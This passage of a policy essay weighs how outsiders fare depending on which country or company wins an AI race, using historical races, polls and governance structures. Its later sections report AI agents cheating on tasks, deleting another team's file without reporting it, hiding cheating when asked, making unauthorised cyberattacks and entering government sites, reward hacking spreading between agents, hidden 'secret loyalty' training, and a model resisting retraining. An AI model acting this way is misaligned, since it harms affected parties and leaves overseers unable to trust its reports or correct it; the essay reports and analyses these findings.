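| Atomic bomb | Not during the war | 4 years | Yes, a great deal | The winner's enemies, its restraint and its secrecy laws |
| Missile gap | Much weaker than feared | The supposed Soviet lead never existed | Less than the race itself did | The risk of nuclear war |
| Moon landing | Yes | 57 years so far | Hardly | Other countries did not need to go |
| Human genome | Yes | Up to 2 years, for 6% of genes | Somewhat | Terms of use and a public competitor |
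| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes, several | Weeks | Somewhat | Contracts, factories and export rules |

The length of a lead is a poor guide to how much it matters to other countries. The longest lead affected outsiders least, while the first vaccines came only weeks apart, yet poorer countries then waited a year for doses. A lead mattered more when other countries needed the technology and could not get it elsewhere. To judge the effect of a six-month lead in AI, an outside country would need to know what it would have to go without during that time and whether it would have to wait longer than six months.

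Good relations with the winner helped less than one might expect. Britain was the closest ally of the United States, and Australia was on excellent terms with Italy, but the American and Italian governments put their own security or supply first when the technology seemed most valuable.

Outsiders did better when they had more than one supplier, especially if one of them gave its work away. That is encouraging for anyone who can use open-weight models. But the models of AI races described earlier favor fewer competitors, because additional teams generally make a disaster more likely. Although more competition is good for outsiders when the main danger is exclusion, it can be bad for them when the main danger is an accident that would harm everyone.

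### How far the comparison with AI holds

These five famous races are a small and biased sample, and a different choice could support a much gloomier conclusion. In the Opium War of 1839–42, Britain used steam-powered warships against a Chinese fleet that had none. Other countries soon had steamships too, but China had already given up Hong Kong Island, and did not get it back until 1997. People seldom call this a technology race, because China wasn't competing, but countries outside the AI race are in much the same position. The example suggests that a temporary lead can do lasting harm if the leader uses it.

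Luck also distorts the sample. The fact that nuclear war did not happen is only modest evidence that it was unlikely. If Kennedy's estimate of the odds was roughly right, the Cuban crisis could easily have ended in nuclear war, and the survivors would now tell the history of the bomb very differently.

None of the five technologies improved itself. With nuclear weapons, for example, the Soviet Union could catch up by repeating what the Americans had done. By Brown's dates, it tested its first thermonuclear weapon nine months after the United States. Historians who count only the more advanced two-stage design put the gap at about three years. Both gaps are shorter than the one for the first atomic bomb. If AI takes over AI research, a follower could repeat all of the leader's steps and still fall further behind.

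Only the nuclear bomb came close to being a threshold technology. Stafford and Trager point out that a nearly finished nuclear weapon is worth very little, whereas AI brings benefits throughout its development. They still think AI may have tipping points, and that the winner of an AI race could dominate others more completely than the winner of any earlier arms race.

The bomb therefore partly supports the dominance view, because for four years one country could destroy cities and no other country could retaliate with the same weapon. But that monopoly did not lead to control of the world, which counts against the strongest version of the view. Its supporters can reply that an AGI would be more useful than a few bombs, and that another winner might have had fewer scruples. Both replies are reasonable, but they rest on claims about AI and its owner that the history of the bomb can't confirm.

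The Moon landing, the genome and the vaccines fit the view that being first matters little. But the genome and the vaccines also show that technology can spread quickly on paper while many people wait for permission or supplies. The missile gap is a reason to demand good evidence of a rival before accepting the risks of a race, but it doesn't support any view of what AGI will do.

Past technology races offer no real precedent for the view that no winner would keep control, because none of these technologies could act against its makers. The nearest parallel is the fear among physicists during the Second World War that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. American scientists calculated before the first test that it would not, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

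## Whether an American or a Chinese win would be better for other countries

An American monopoly on the atomic bomb was much safer for most countries than a German one would have been. The most likely winners of the AI race are American and Chinese. This comparison of how they might treat other countries assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. That sets c to 1 in the formula, so the outsider's stake comes only from differences in D, the outsider's outcome under the winner's dominance, and S, its outcome if the technology spreads.

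Tomás B. (2025), who is neither American nor Chinese, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on an internet forum. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government. Tomás B. complained that people such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat it as an axiom that an American AGI would be better, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

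One contributor doubted that anyone is choosing between an American AGI and a Chinese one, and thought the likelier choice was between an American AGI that China matches 6 to 12 months later and one that it matches after 3 to 6 months. Others thought American developers were more likely to keep control of their AI, because far more people in the United States work on that problem. But a ruling party that fears every rival, such as China's, might be quicker to shut down a dangerous system.

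### The case for an American win

Contributors to the thread pointed out that American voters, judges, journalists and charities can obstruct someone who tries to use an early AGI to seize power. In China, the Communist Party has much more control over these groups. A free press also makes it more likely that the world will learn of a reckless decision or a near-disaster. One contributor contrasted this with China's suppression of information about the origins of Covid-19.

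Elections would give Americans a few chances to change direction before the changes AGI brought became permanent. If AGI took away most people's income, they could vote for a government that taxed AGI's owners and paid everyone an allowance. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to replace their leaders.

These institutions protect foreigners only indirectly. A Kenyan can't vote in an American election and has few rights in an American court. But American reporters revealed the torture of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004, and American protesters helped end the war in Vietnam. American politicians have also won support for expensive foreign aid. The US government estimates that its HIV programme, begun in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives.

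The Chinese government's treatment of its minorities is a bad sign for anyone else it might rule. One contributor judged the police state in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, to be harsher than anything the United States has done to its own citizens. Another mentioned Hong Kong, where China promised to preserve political freedoms and then imprisoned people who insisted on them.

AI could also make such rule permanent. Dictators have always needed many people to help them. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, roughly one for every 60. Some of a dictator's helpers may refuse orders, as the Chinese general Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he was told to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A government with AI that read every message and directed armed drones would depend much less on people. An American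 government could use AI in the same way, but it would first have to overcome independent courts and competitive elections, which China doesn't have. Other countries would be in the most danger if the winner ruled them directly or sold the same tools to their governments.

### The case for doubt

American institutions have weakened. Freedom House, an American group that the US government long funded, gave the United States 94 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in 2010 and 84 in 2025. China's score was still far lower in 2025, at 9. But if AGI arrived under an American president who ignored the courts, that president might use it before voters could choose a replacement.

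Elections also make American promises less reliable. In 2025 a new administration closed the country's main foreign aid agency and cut health programmes that earlier administrations had supported for decades. A country that stayed out of the race in return for a promised share of AGI's benefits could lose that share after any later American election.

The United States has often used force or subversion abroad while being a democracy. It helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, perhaps partly because it had less power to use, but it threatens Taiwan and has rammed Philippine ships in disputed waters. The only direct evidence of how either country behaves with an overwhelming weapon is the restraint the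 United States showed in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, under leaders who are now long dead.

China says it wants to share AI. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored its United Nations resolution on helping poorer states develop the technology. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and its premier, Li Qiang, warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese developers have also given away far better models than most American developers have. But sharing is easy for a country that is behind, and China has been less generous where it leads. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States. A Chinese winner would probably treat AGI at least partly the same way.

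Contributors to the thread also disagreed about whether China or the United States would share the wealth more evenly. One expected the Party to do so, because most of the gains from American growth in recent decades had gone to the rich. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and thinks hardship builds character, and thought the United States was more likely to change its economic system because its voters can demand it.

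Almost all of this argument is about how the winner would treat its own citizens, but a government could pay every American or every Chinese person a generous income and give foreigners nothing. The thread's only evidence about how the winner would treat foreigners is an anecdote. One contributor had found that American intellectuals at least argue about what they owe the rest of the world, while people in China were puzzled that a country would do anything but put itself first.

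An American AGI would also start out privately owned. A company with customers around the world has a commercial reason to serve foreigners, which a government may lack. But foreigners can't vote out the company's management, just as they can't vote out Xi, and Americans can't vote it out either. This weakens the democratic case for an American win, because elections protect people from an AGI only if elected officials can tell its owner what to do.

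### Whether almost any winner would do

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that the winner's nationality would matter very little if AI brought thousands of years of progress in a short time and still did what its owner wanted. He says that Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. AI would also create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over how to divide it, and anyone who is "not actively a sadist" could let people enjoy it. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet this condition, though he admits that his argument depends heavily on it.

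He claims that D in the formula would be about the same under almost any winner. He limits this claim to the world after an enormous change, but says he cares a lot about how much power these men have today.

His case is stronger because a ruler would need very little kindness to make outsiders rich. If world output grew a thousandfold and the winner gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces now.

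However, a completely secure government might still repress its people. By 1937 Stalin had beaten every organised rival in the Soviet Union, yet over the next two years his police shot about 680,000 people. Alexander could answer that Stalin still feared plots and a German invasion, and that a superintelligence could reassure him. But governments also control people for reasons other than fear. Chinese officials imposed the one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, because they thought the country had too many people and believed they were entitled to decide how many children each couple had. A completely secure government would be freer to carry out such plans.

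AI would also make repression easier. Suppose silencing a critic is worth 10 to a ruler, but the drawbacks, in police time and public anger, come to 20, so the ruler doesn't do it. With AGI, the critic is hardly a threat, and silencing them is worth only 1. But if AGI also reduces the drawbacks to 0.1, the ruler now has a reason to silence the critic, because even this smaller benefit outweighs them.

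Wealth doesn't settle every argument either. Hong Kong was one of the richest places in Asia in 2019, when hundreds of thousands of its people marched against a law that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. However rich everyone became, Beijing and Taipei could not both have the final say over Taiwan. Alexander accepts that people would still compete for status and disagree about matters such as who may have children. He is content to leave these to the winner's usual institutions, whether that means the US constitution, China's National People's Congress or Meta's corporate charter, but outsiders have no vote in any of them.

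Even small differences could also last for a very long time. China has changed course before, when Deng Xiaoping reversed much of Mao's economic policy within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. If a government has a 1% chance of losing power each year, it has a 37% chance of surviving for a century. If automated police and loyal AI advisers cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, its chance of surviving the century rises to 99%. It can then expect to last 10,000 years instead of 100, so a slightly worse policy would do damage for a hundred times as long.

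The policies most at risk of becoming permanent may concern beings who can't object, such as animals or AI systems with feelings, if any ever exist. Rulers who thought such beings didn't matter could harm vast numbers of them without intending to be cruel. Neither country treats farm animals well today, so this is more a reason to keep future decisions open than a reason to prefer either winner. A system with regular changes of government is better able to keep those decisions open, as long as AGI doesn't put an end to such changes.

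Alexander concludes that the choice of winner isn't worth a reduction in humanity's chance of survival. The formula shows when he would be right. Suppose dominance is certain, loss of control is worth 0, and B has a 90% chance of keeping control. If an outsider would get 80 under A and 75 under B, A is the better winner only if its chance of keeping control is above about 84%. Racing to make A win would be a mistake if it pushed A's chance below that. But if the outsider would get only 40 under B, A would be the better winner with any chance above 45%.

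So his conclusion depends on D being nearly equal, and there is little evidence that it is. That assumption is most plausible for people who mainly want to be safe, healthy and comfortable. People who care about governing themselves, or who belong to a group that one of the possible winners already persecutes, have good reason to expect a large difference.

### How national values could spread through AI

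A country's values could influence other countries without conquest. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways this might happen. Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants the United States to prevail but argues that American leaders are focusing on the wrong contest.

In the winner-takes-all model, the country that gets far enough ahead spreads its way of life as a side effect. British law, language and institutions spread around the world partly because Britain industrialised first. If AI works this way, a country that prefers American values should want the United States to win and need not worry much about how it wins. Drexel thinks AI probably won't work this way, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

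In the second model, developers build values into their products, deliberately or not. Chinese regulations require AI models to "uphold core socialist values", while American companies write their own principles. The effect on other countries then depends on whose AI they use, which may not be the best available. Drexel fears that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American products and spread around the world. Chinese "smart city" systems with built-in surveillance are already spreading in poorer countries. Drexel doesn't assume that American products help democracy either, since people also use AI to make fake videos and political messages tailored to manipulate particular voters.

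The third model is about shared rules. Early in the Cold War, few people expected the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on anything about nuclear weapons, but over several decades they did. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and made the United States look like the responsible superpower. Drexel thinks whoever proposes workable rules for AI will gain a similar advantage. Being first to AGI would help a country set the rules, but that country would also need a rival willing to sign them. Other countries might then have to live with an agreement they had no part in writing.

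The history of the internet suggests that who uses a technology can matter more than who makes it. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, but China added the Great Firewall, used its part of the network for surveillance and censorship, and now exports the technology to other governments. Drexel uses this as a warning to Washington, but the example also weakens the argument that AI will carry its maker's values. A dictator can use an American model to find critics, and a democracy that runs a Chinese model can do so under its own privacy laws. For many people, the values of their own government will matter more than those of the country that built the AI.

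### Political content in today's models

Tests have found clear traces of Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's models. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive facts often appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its final answer, so the model had the information but had been trained to leave it out. The same year, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, but its result points in the same direction as the independent audit.

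American models have a slant too, though less of it comes from government orders. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues put questions from international opinion surveys to an Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes. The model is now very old, and its successors may do better.

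In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked Chinese and Western models to describe several thousand political figures, then had each model judge how favourable its own descriptions were. Western models described supporters of liberal democracy more favourably, while Chinese models favoured figures who fitted official Chinese views. The same model's judgements also varied with the language of the question. Western models differed from one another too, so an American winner would have no single set of American values to spread.

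A company's owner can also influence its models' answers. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. That month, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it does not restrict what companies sell to other customers, but it gives developers who want government contracts a reason to please the president.

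These slants probably affect outsiders less than they seem to. Someone who uses AI to diagnose a crop disease won't be affected by its answers about Taiwan, though a school that uses it to teach history might be. Outsiders can also change an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions DeepSeek had censored. Outsiders can't do this to a closed American model, so the more heavily censored models are easier to correct, provided that Chinese developers keep releasing the weights and someone in the country using them has the skill to retrain them.

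### What people in other countries think

International surveys show no general preference for an American win. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, whether they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) concluded that many people trusted neither the United States nor China. In 2026, Pew asked the same question in a different group of countries, as part of a survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries (Silver, Wike and colleagues, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

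The table gives medians, so half the countries in each group had a higher figure and half a lower one. The last row comes from another Pew report, Schulman, Silver and colleagues' *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026).

| Question | When and where | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust it to regulate AI? | January–April 2025, 25 countries | 37% | 27% | 53% |
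| Do you trust it to regulate AI? | February–June 2026, 7 middle-income countries | 35% | 43% | 34% |
| Does it interfere in other countries' affairs? | February–May 2026, 17 middle-income countries | 75% | 45% | Not compared |

The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists the places where China came first: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of them was in the 2025 survey, so the first two rows do not show that world opinion reversed within a year. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) presented the result as a win for China, but CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and its report covered only 12 countries and regions.

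Medians also hide large differences between countries. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), at least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, but most European publics did not. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, while only 7% trusted it in Japan. Many Kenyans and Nigerians evidently trusted both countries. Americans were divided over their own government, with 44% trusting it and 47% not.

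The answers may reflect a country's general image more than its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. For China the figures were 55% and 21%. General opinion has lately moved in China's favour. Schulman and colleagues surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries and found the United States more popular than China in only six. In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. Most of this shift happened under one American president, so a different one might reverse some of it.

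More people still say that the American government respects its people's freedoms than say the same of the Chinese government, though the gap has narrowed sharply. In Sweden, the share who say the American government does fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026.

People do not necessarily trust the country they think is ahead in AI. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Test results suggest they were wrong. China did worse on trust in the same poll, and more than 90% of respondents expected AI to transform the world (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Trust in both countries may be falling, as a separate global survey found declining confidence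 in American and Chinese leadership (Ruberry, 2026, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*).

None of this shows which country would be the better winner, because people can misjudge a foreign government, and trusting one to regulate AI isn't the same as wanting it to have AGI first. But the people nearest to each power seem to judge it by what it does to them. In the Philippines, which has a territorial dispute with China, 81% call the United States a reliable partner and 42% say the same of China. In Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, 36% call the United States reliable and 84% say the same of China.

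## Whether it matters which company wins and who controls it

If the US wins, AGI would belong to one company, most likely OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies work under the same laws and hire from the same small pool of researchers. An outsider has reason to prefer one of them only if it would take more care with a dangerous system or answer to different people. Even then, which company wins matters only while the company, rather than the US government, decides what its AI does.

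### How often their models cheat

The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The testers put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeat each variant five times. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

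| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

SpaceXAI's model did far worse than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is less certain which of those two did better. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable 5.2 has a similar range, the top of that range is almost as high as Astra's score. Results also vary so much between models from the same company that the company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

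Gray Swan has ties to OpenAI. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI has described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers.

British government tests reflect less well on the leading companies. In July, testers gave five frontier models cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra,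 which did so well in Gray Swan's test, came out only two months later, so a company's record can change quickly in either direction.

### What such tests can't show about stronger systems

Small changes to a test can greatly change the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to demonstrate its ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts, but in none of five attempts after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help. The first result may therefore reflect a misunderstanding as much as dishonesty, though the model never disclosed that it had used the program.

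AI agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. A company with AGI would probably run many thousands of copies together, so a low cheating rate among agents tested alone would give only limited reassurance.

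A more capable system can also do things that a test designer never thought of. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. Staff found them while using the model inside the company, after its standard tests had missed them. Even if a rate measured today stayed the same, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs, and an AGI might need to do serious harm only once.

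### What the companies have given up for safety

A company's willingness to lose time or money is better evidence of care than its promises. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

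OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, after its agents had entered government websites without permission. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

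The two pauses add up to about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the longest lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4's, though they covered only part of OpenAI's work. But OpenAI paused after its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its safeguards already prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. That may be true, but an outsider can't easily tell a company that has no need to pause from one that has missed a problem.

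The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but seven independent experts did the grading, rating nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth. SpaceXAI, which the index lists as xAI, failed, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Alibaba and Zhipu both ranked above it, so an outsider who cares most about caution can't prefer every American company to every Chinese one.

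The grades rest on evidence collected before 3 June, so they miss both of OpenAI's pauses. They also combine research, governance and openness, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely a given model works. No company scored above a C− on planning for the most extreme dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger lines, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An outsider has fairly good evidence for preferring OpenAI or Anthropic to SpaceXAI, but very little for choosing between the two.

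### Who can overrule the people in charge

A careful company can change its mind, so it also matters who could stop its managers from doing something reckless or selfish.

| Company | Who could overrule its chief executive | Promise to share the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, most of which a separate trust elects | The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares |
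| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board | The foundation owned about a quarter of the company in late 2025 |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes | No comparable pledge |
| Meta | No one, because Mark Zuckerberg runs it and holds most of the votes | Zuckerberg has pledged 99% of his shares to philanthropic causes |
| SpaceXAI | No one, because Elon Musk runs it and has long held most of SpaceX's votes | Musk has pledged to give away at least half his wealth |

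Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly hold company stock, so they do not profit when the company takes risks. But a holding company owned by the founders has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the directors the trust chooses. The founders lose that power if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. There is no public record of the trust using its directors to overrule the founders, so nobody knows whether it would.

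OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. In 2025 it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). The OpenAI Foundation says its safety committee oversees safety practices "across all of OpenAI", and the committee can stop a release. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined it in September 2026. Below the committee is an internal group of safety advisers, whose recommendations the company's leaders can reject under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to do so. The foundation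 also has a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees largely avoid, because stopping a profitable model would lower the value of the foundation's shares.

Google's founders could replace its board but no longer run the company. The same reviewers could not tell who inside DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence and gave up in 2021.

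Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are supposed to serve humanity, but the public can't elect or remove their members. The closest thing to public representatives are the attorneys general of two American states, who can enforce OpenAI's commitments but answer to their own states' voters.

The pledges to share are also weaker than they sound, because the donors choose who benefits and most of the value of an AGI company would go to its other shareholders. OpenAI once had a much stronger rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and gave anything above that to the nonprofit. If a $1 billion stake had grown to $1 trillion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $900 billion. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, so the investor would now keep the full $1 trillion.

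*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. No leading developer is known to have signed one. Until one does, people outside the winning company must depend on a few very rich Americans to share its profits voluntarily.

### How far a government can bend a company

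In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline in late February and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic still refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign enemies. In March a federal judge in California blocked much of this punishment, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

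Anthropic kept its exceptions, and by the third quarter its revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. A large company with private customers and access to independent courts can evidently refuse an American government and survive. But within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. One company's refusal can't restrict how the government uses AI as long as the government can turn to a competitor without the same restrictions.

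People outside the United States had little to gain from the dispute. The surveillance exception protected people in the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported lawful spying on other countries. Anthropic also could not always tell what the military did with its model. Reports linked Claude to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) recounts that Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude. Amodei said that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

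The government has had more success in controlling who gets new models. In June it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Both companies complied. By December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and three bills in Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that one of them would require a licence for each advanced model, which would in effect make the administration's current practice law.

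These powers could protect outsiders from a careless company, but they also let the government decide which outsiders get the technology. Differences between companies therefore matter more to someone worried about an accident than to someone worried about losing access.

### One Western project or several

The US government could go further and merge the leading companies into one project. The research organisation Forethought considered this idea in a tentative note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between Western companies, which is a source of danger in the models described earlier. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it seems, because regulation could also make the race less intense, and rivals sometimes compete to be safer or expose faults in each other's systems.

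It is unclear how merging American AI efforts into a single government project would affect the race with China. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China could respond with a merger of its own. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

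Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the state, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to keep AGI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying to steal it.

The clearest difference for outsiders is access to the best models. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models at reasonable prices, while a monopoly can keep its best system for itself. The government could require the project to let many firms adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought points out that the government could drop this policy whenever it liked, whereas competing companies have to sell access to stay in business.

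The paper leans against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but treats this conclusion as far from certain. It argues that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

### How a monopoly could help a small group seize power

Coup plotters and established dictators both need many helpers, and AI could replace those helpers. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

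Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would make a coup with AI easier. No rival would have a comparable system to resist with, and the project would have no commercial reason to share its own. It would also work closely with the president, which would merge two centres of power. And fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If each company independently had a 30% chance of discovering such a plot in time, the chance that at least one of four would discover it is 76%.

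Having several companies also creates more places where a plot could begin. If each of four companies is as likely to produce a plot as a single project would be, the others must foil three out of every four plots to keep the overall risk the same. That could be realistic if the companies can inspect each other's models and warn the public, but much less so if they all work in secret for the same president.

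Who controls AGI also matters to other countries. If a small group used it to escape the voters, courts and journalists who restrain American leaders, other countries would face a dominant American dictatorship, and it would hardly matter which company had built the system.

### When the choice of company would survive a takeover

A government that seized the winning company could cancel its founders' votes, its charitable pledges and its rules on military use within a day, but the behavior trained into its AI would last longer. For instance, Anthropic's published principles for Claude instruct the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If the model had been successfully trained to do this, and the new owners had no time to undo the training, its refusals could protect people even after the company had lost control.

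The new owners would probably try to retrain the model. An AI that resisted retraining might stop a dictator, but it would also prevent careful people from correcting a dangerous fault. Developers therefore can't make a model's good behaviour permanent without giving up some of their ability to control it.

In the formula for an outsider's stake, a government takeover gives both companies the same D and S, because the same government would decide how to treat outsiders whichever company won. Only c, the chance of keeping control, can still differ. Suppose outsiders would get 55 if control held and nothing otherwise. If company A's methods gave a 90% chance of control and company B's gave 80%, outsiders could expect 49.5 if A won and 44 if B won, so the stake would be 5.5. Suppose that without a takeover, B would treat outsiders worse and leave them with 45 if control held. They could then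 expect only 36 if B won, and the stake would be 13.5. If a takeover had an 80% chance of happening, the average stake would be about 7.

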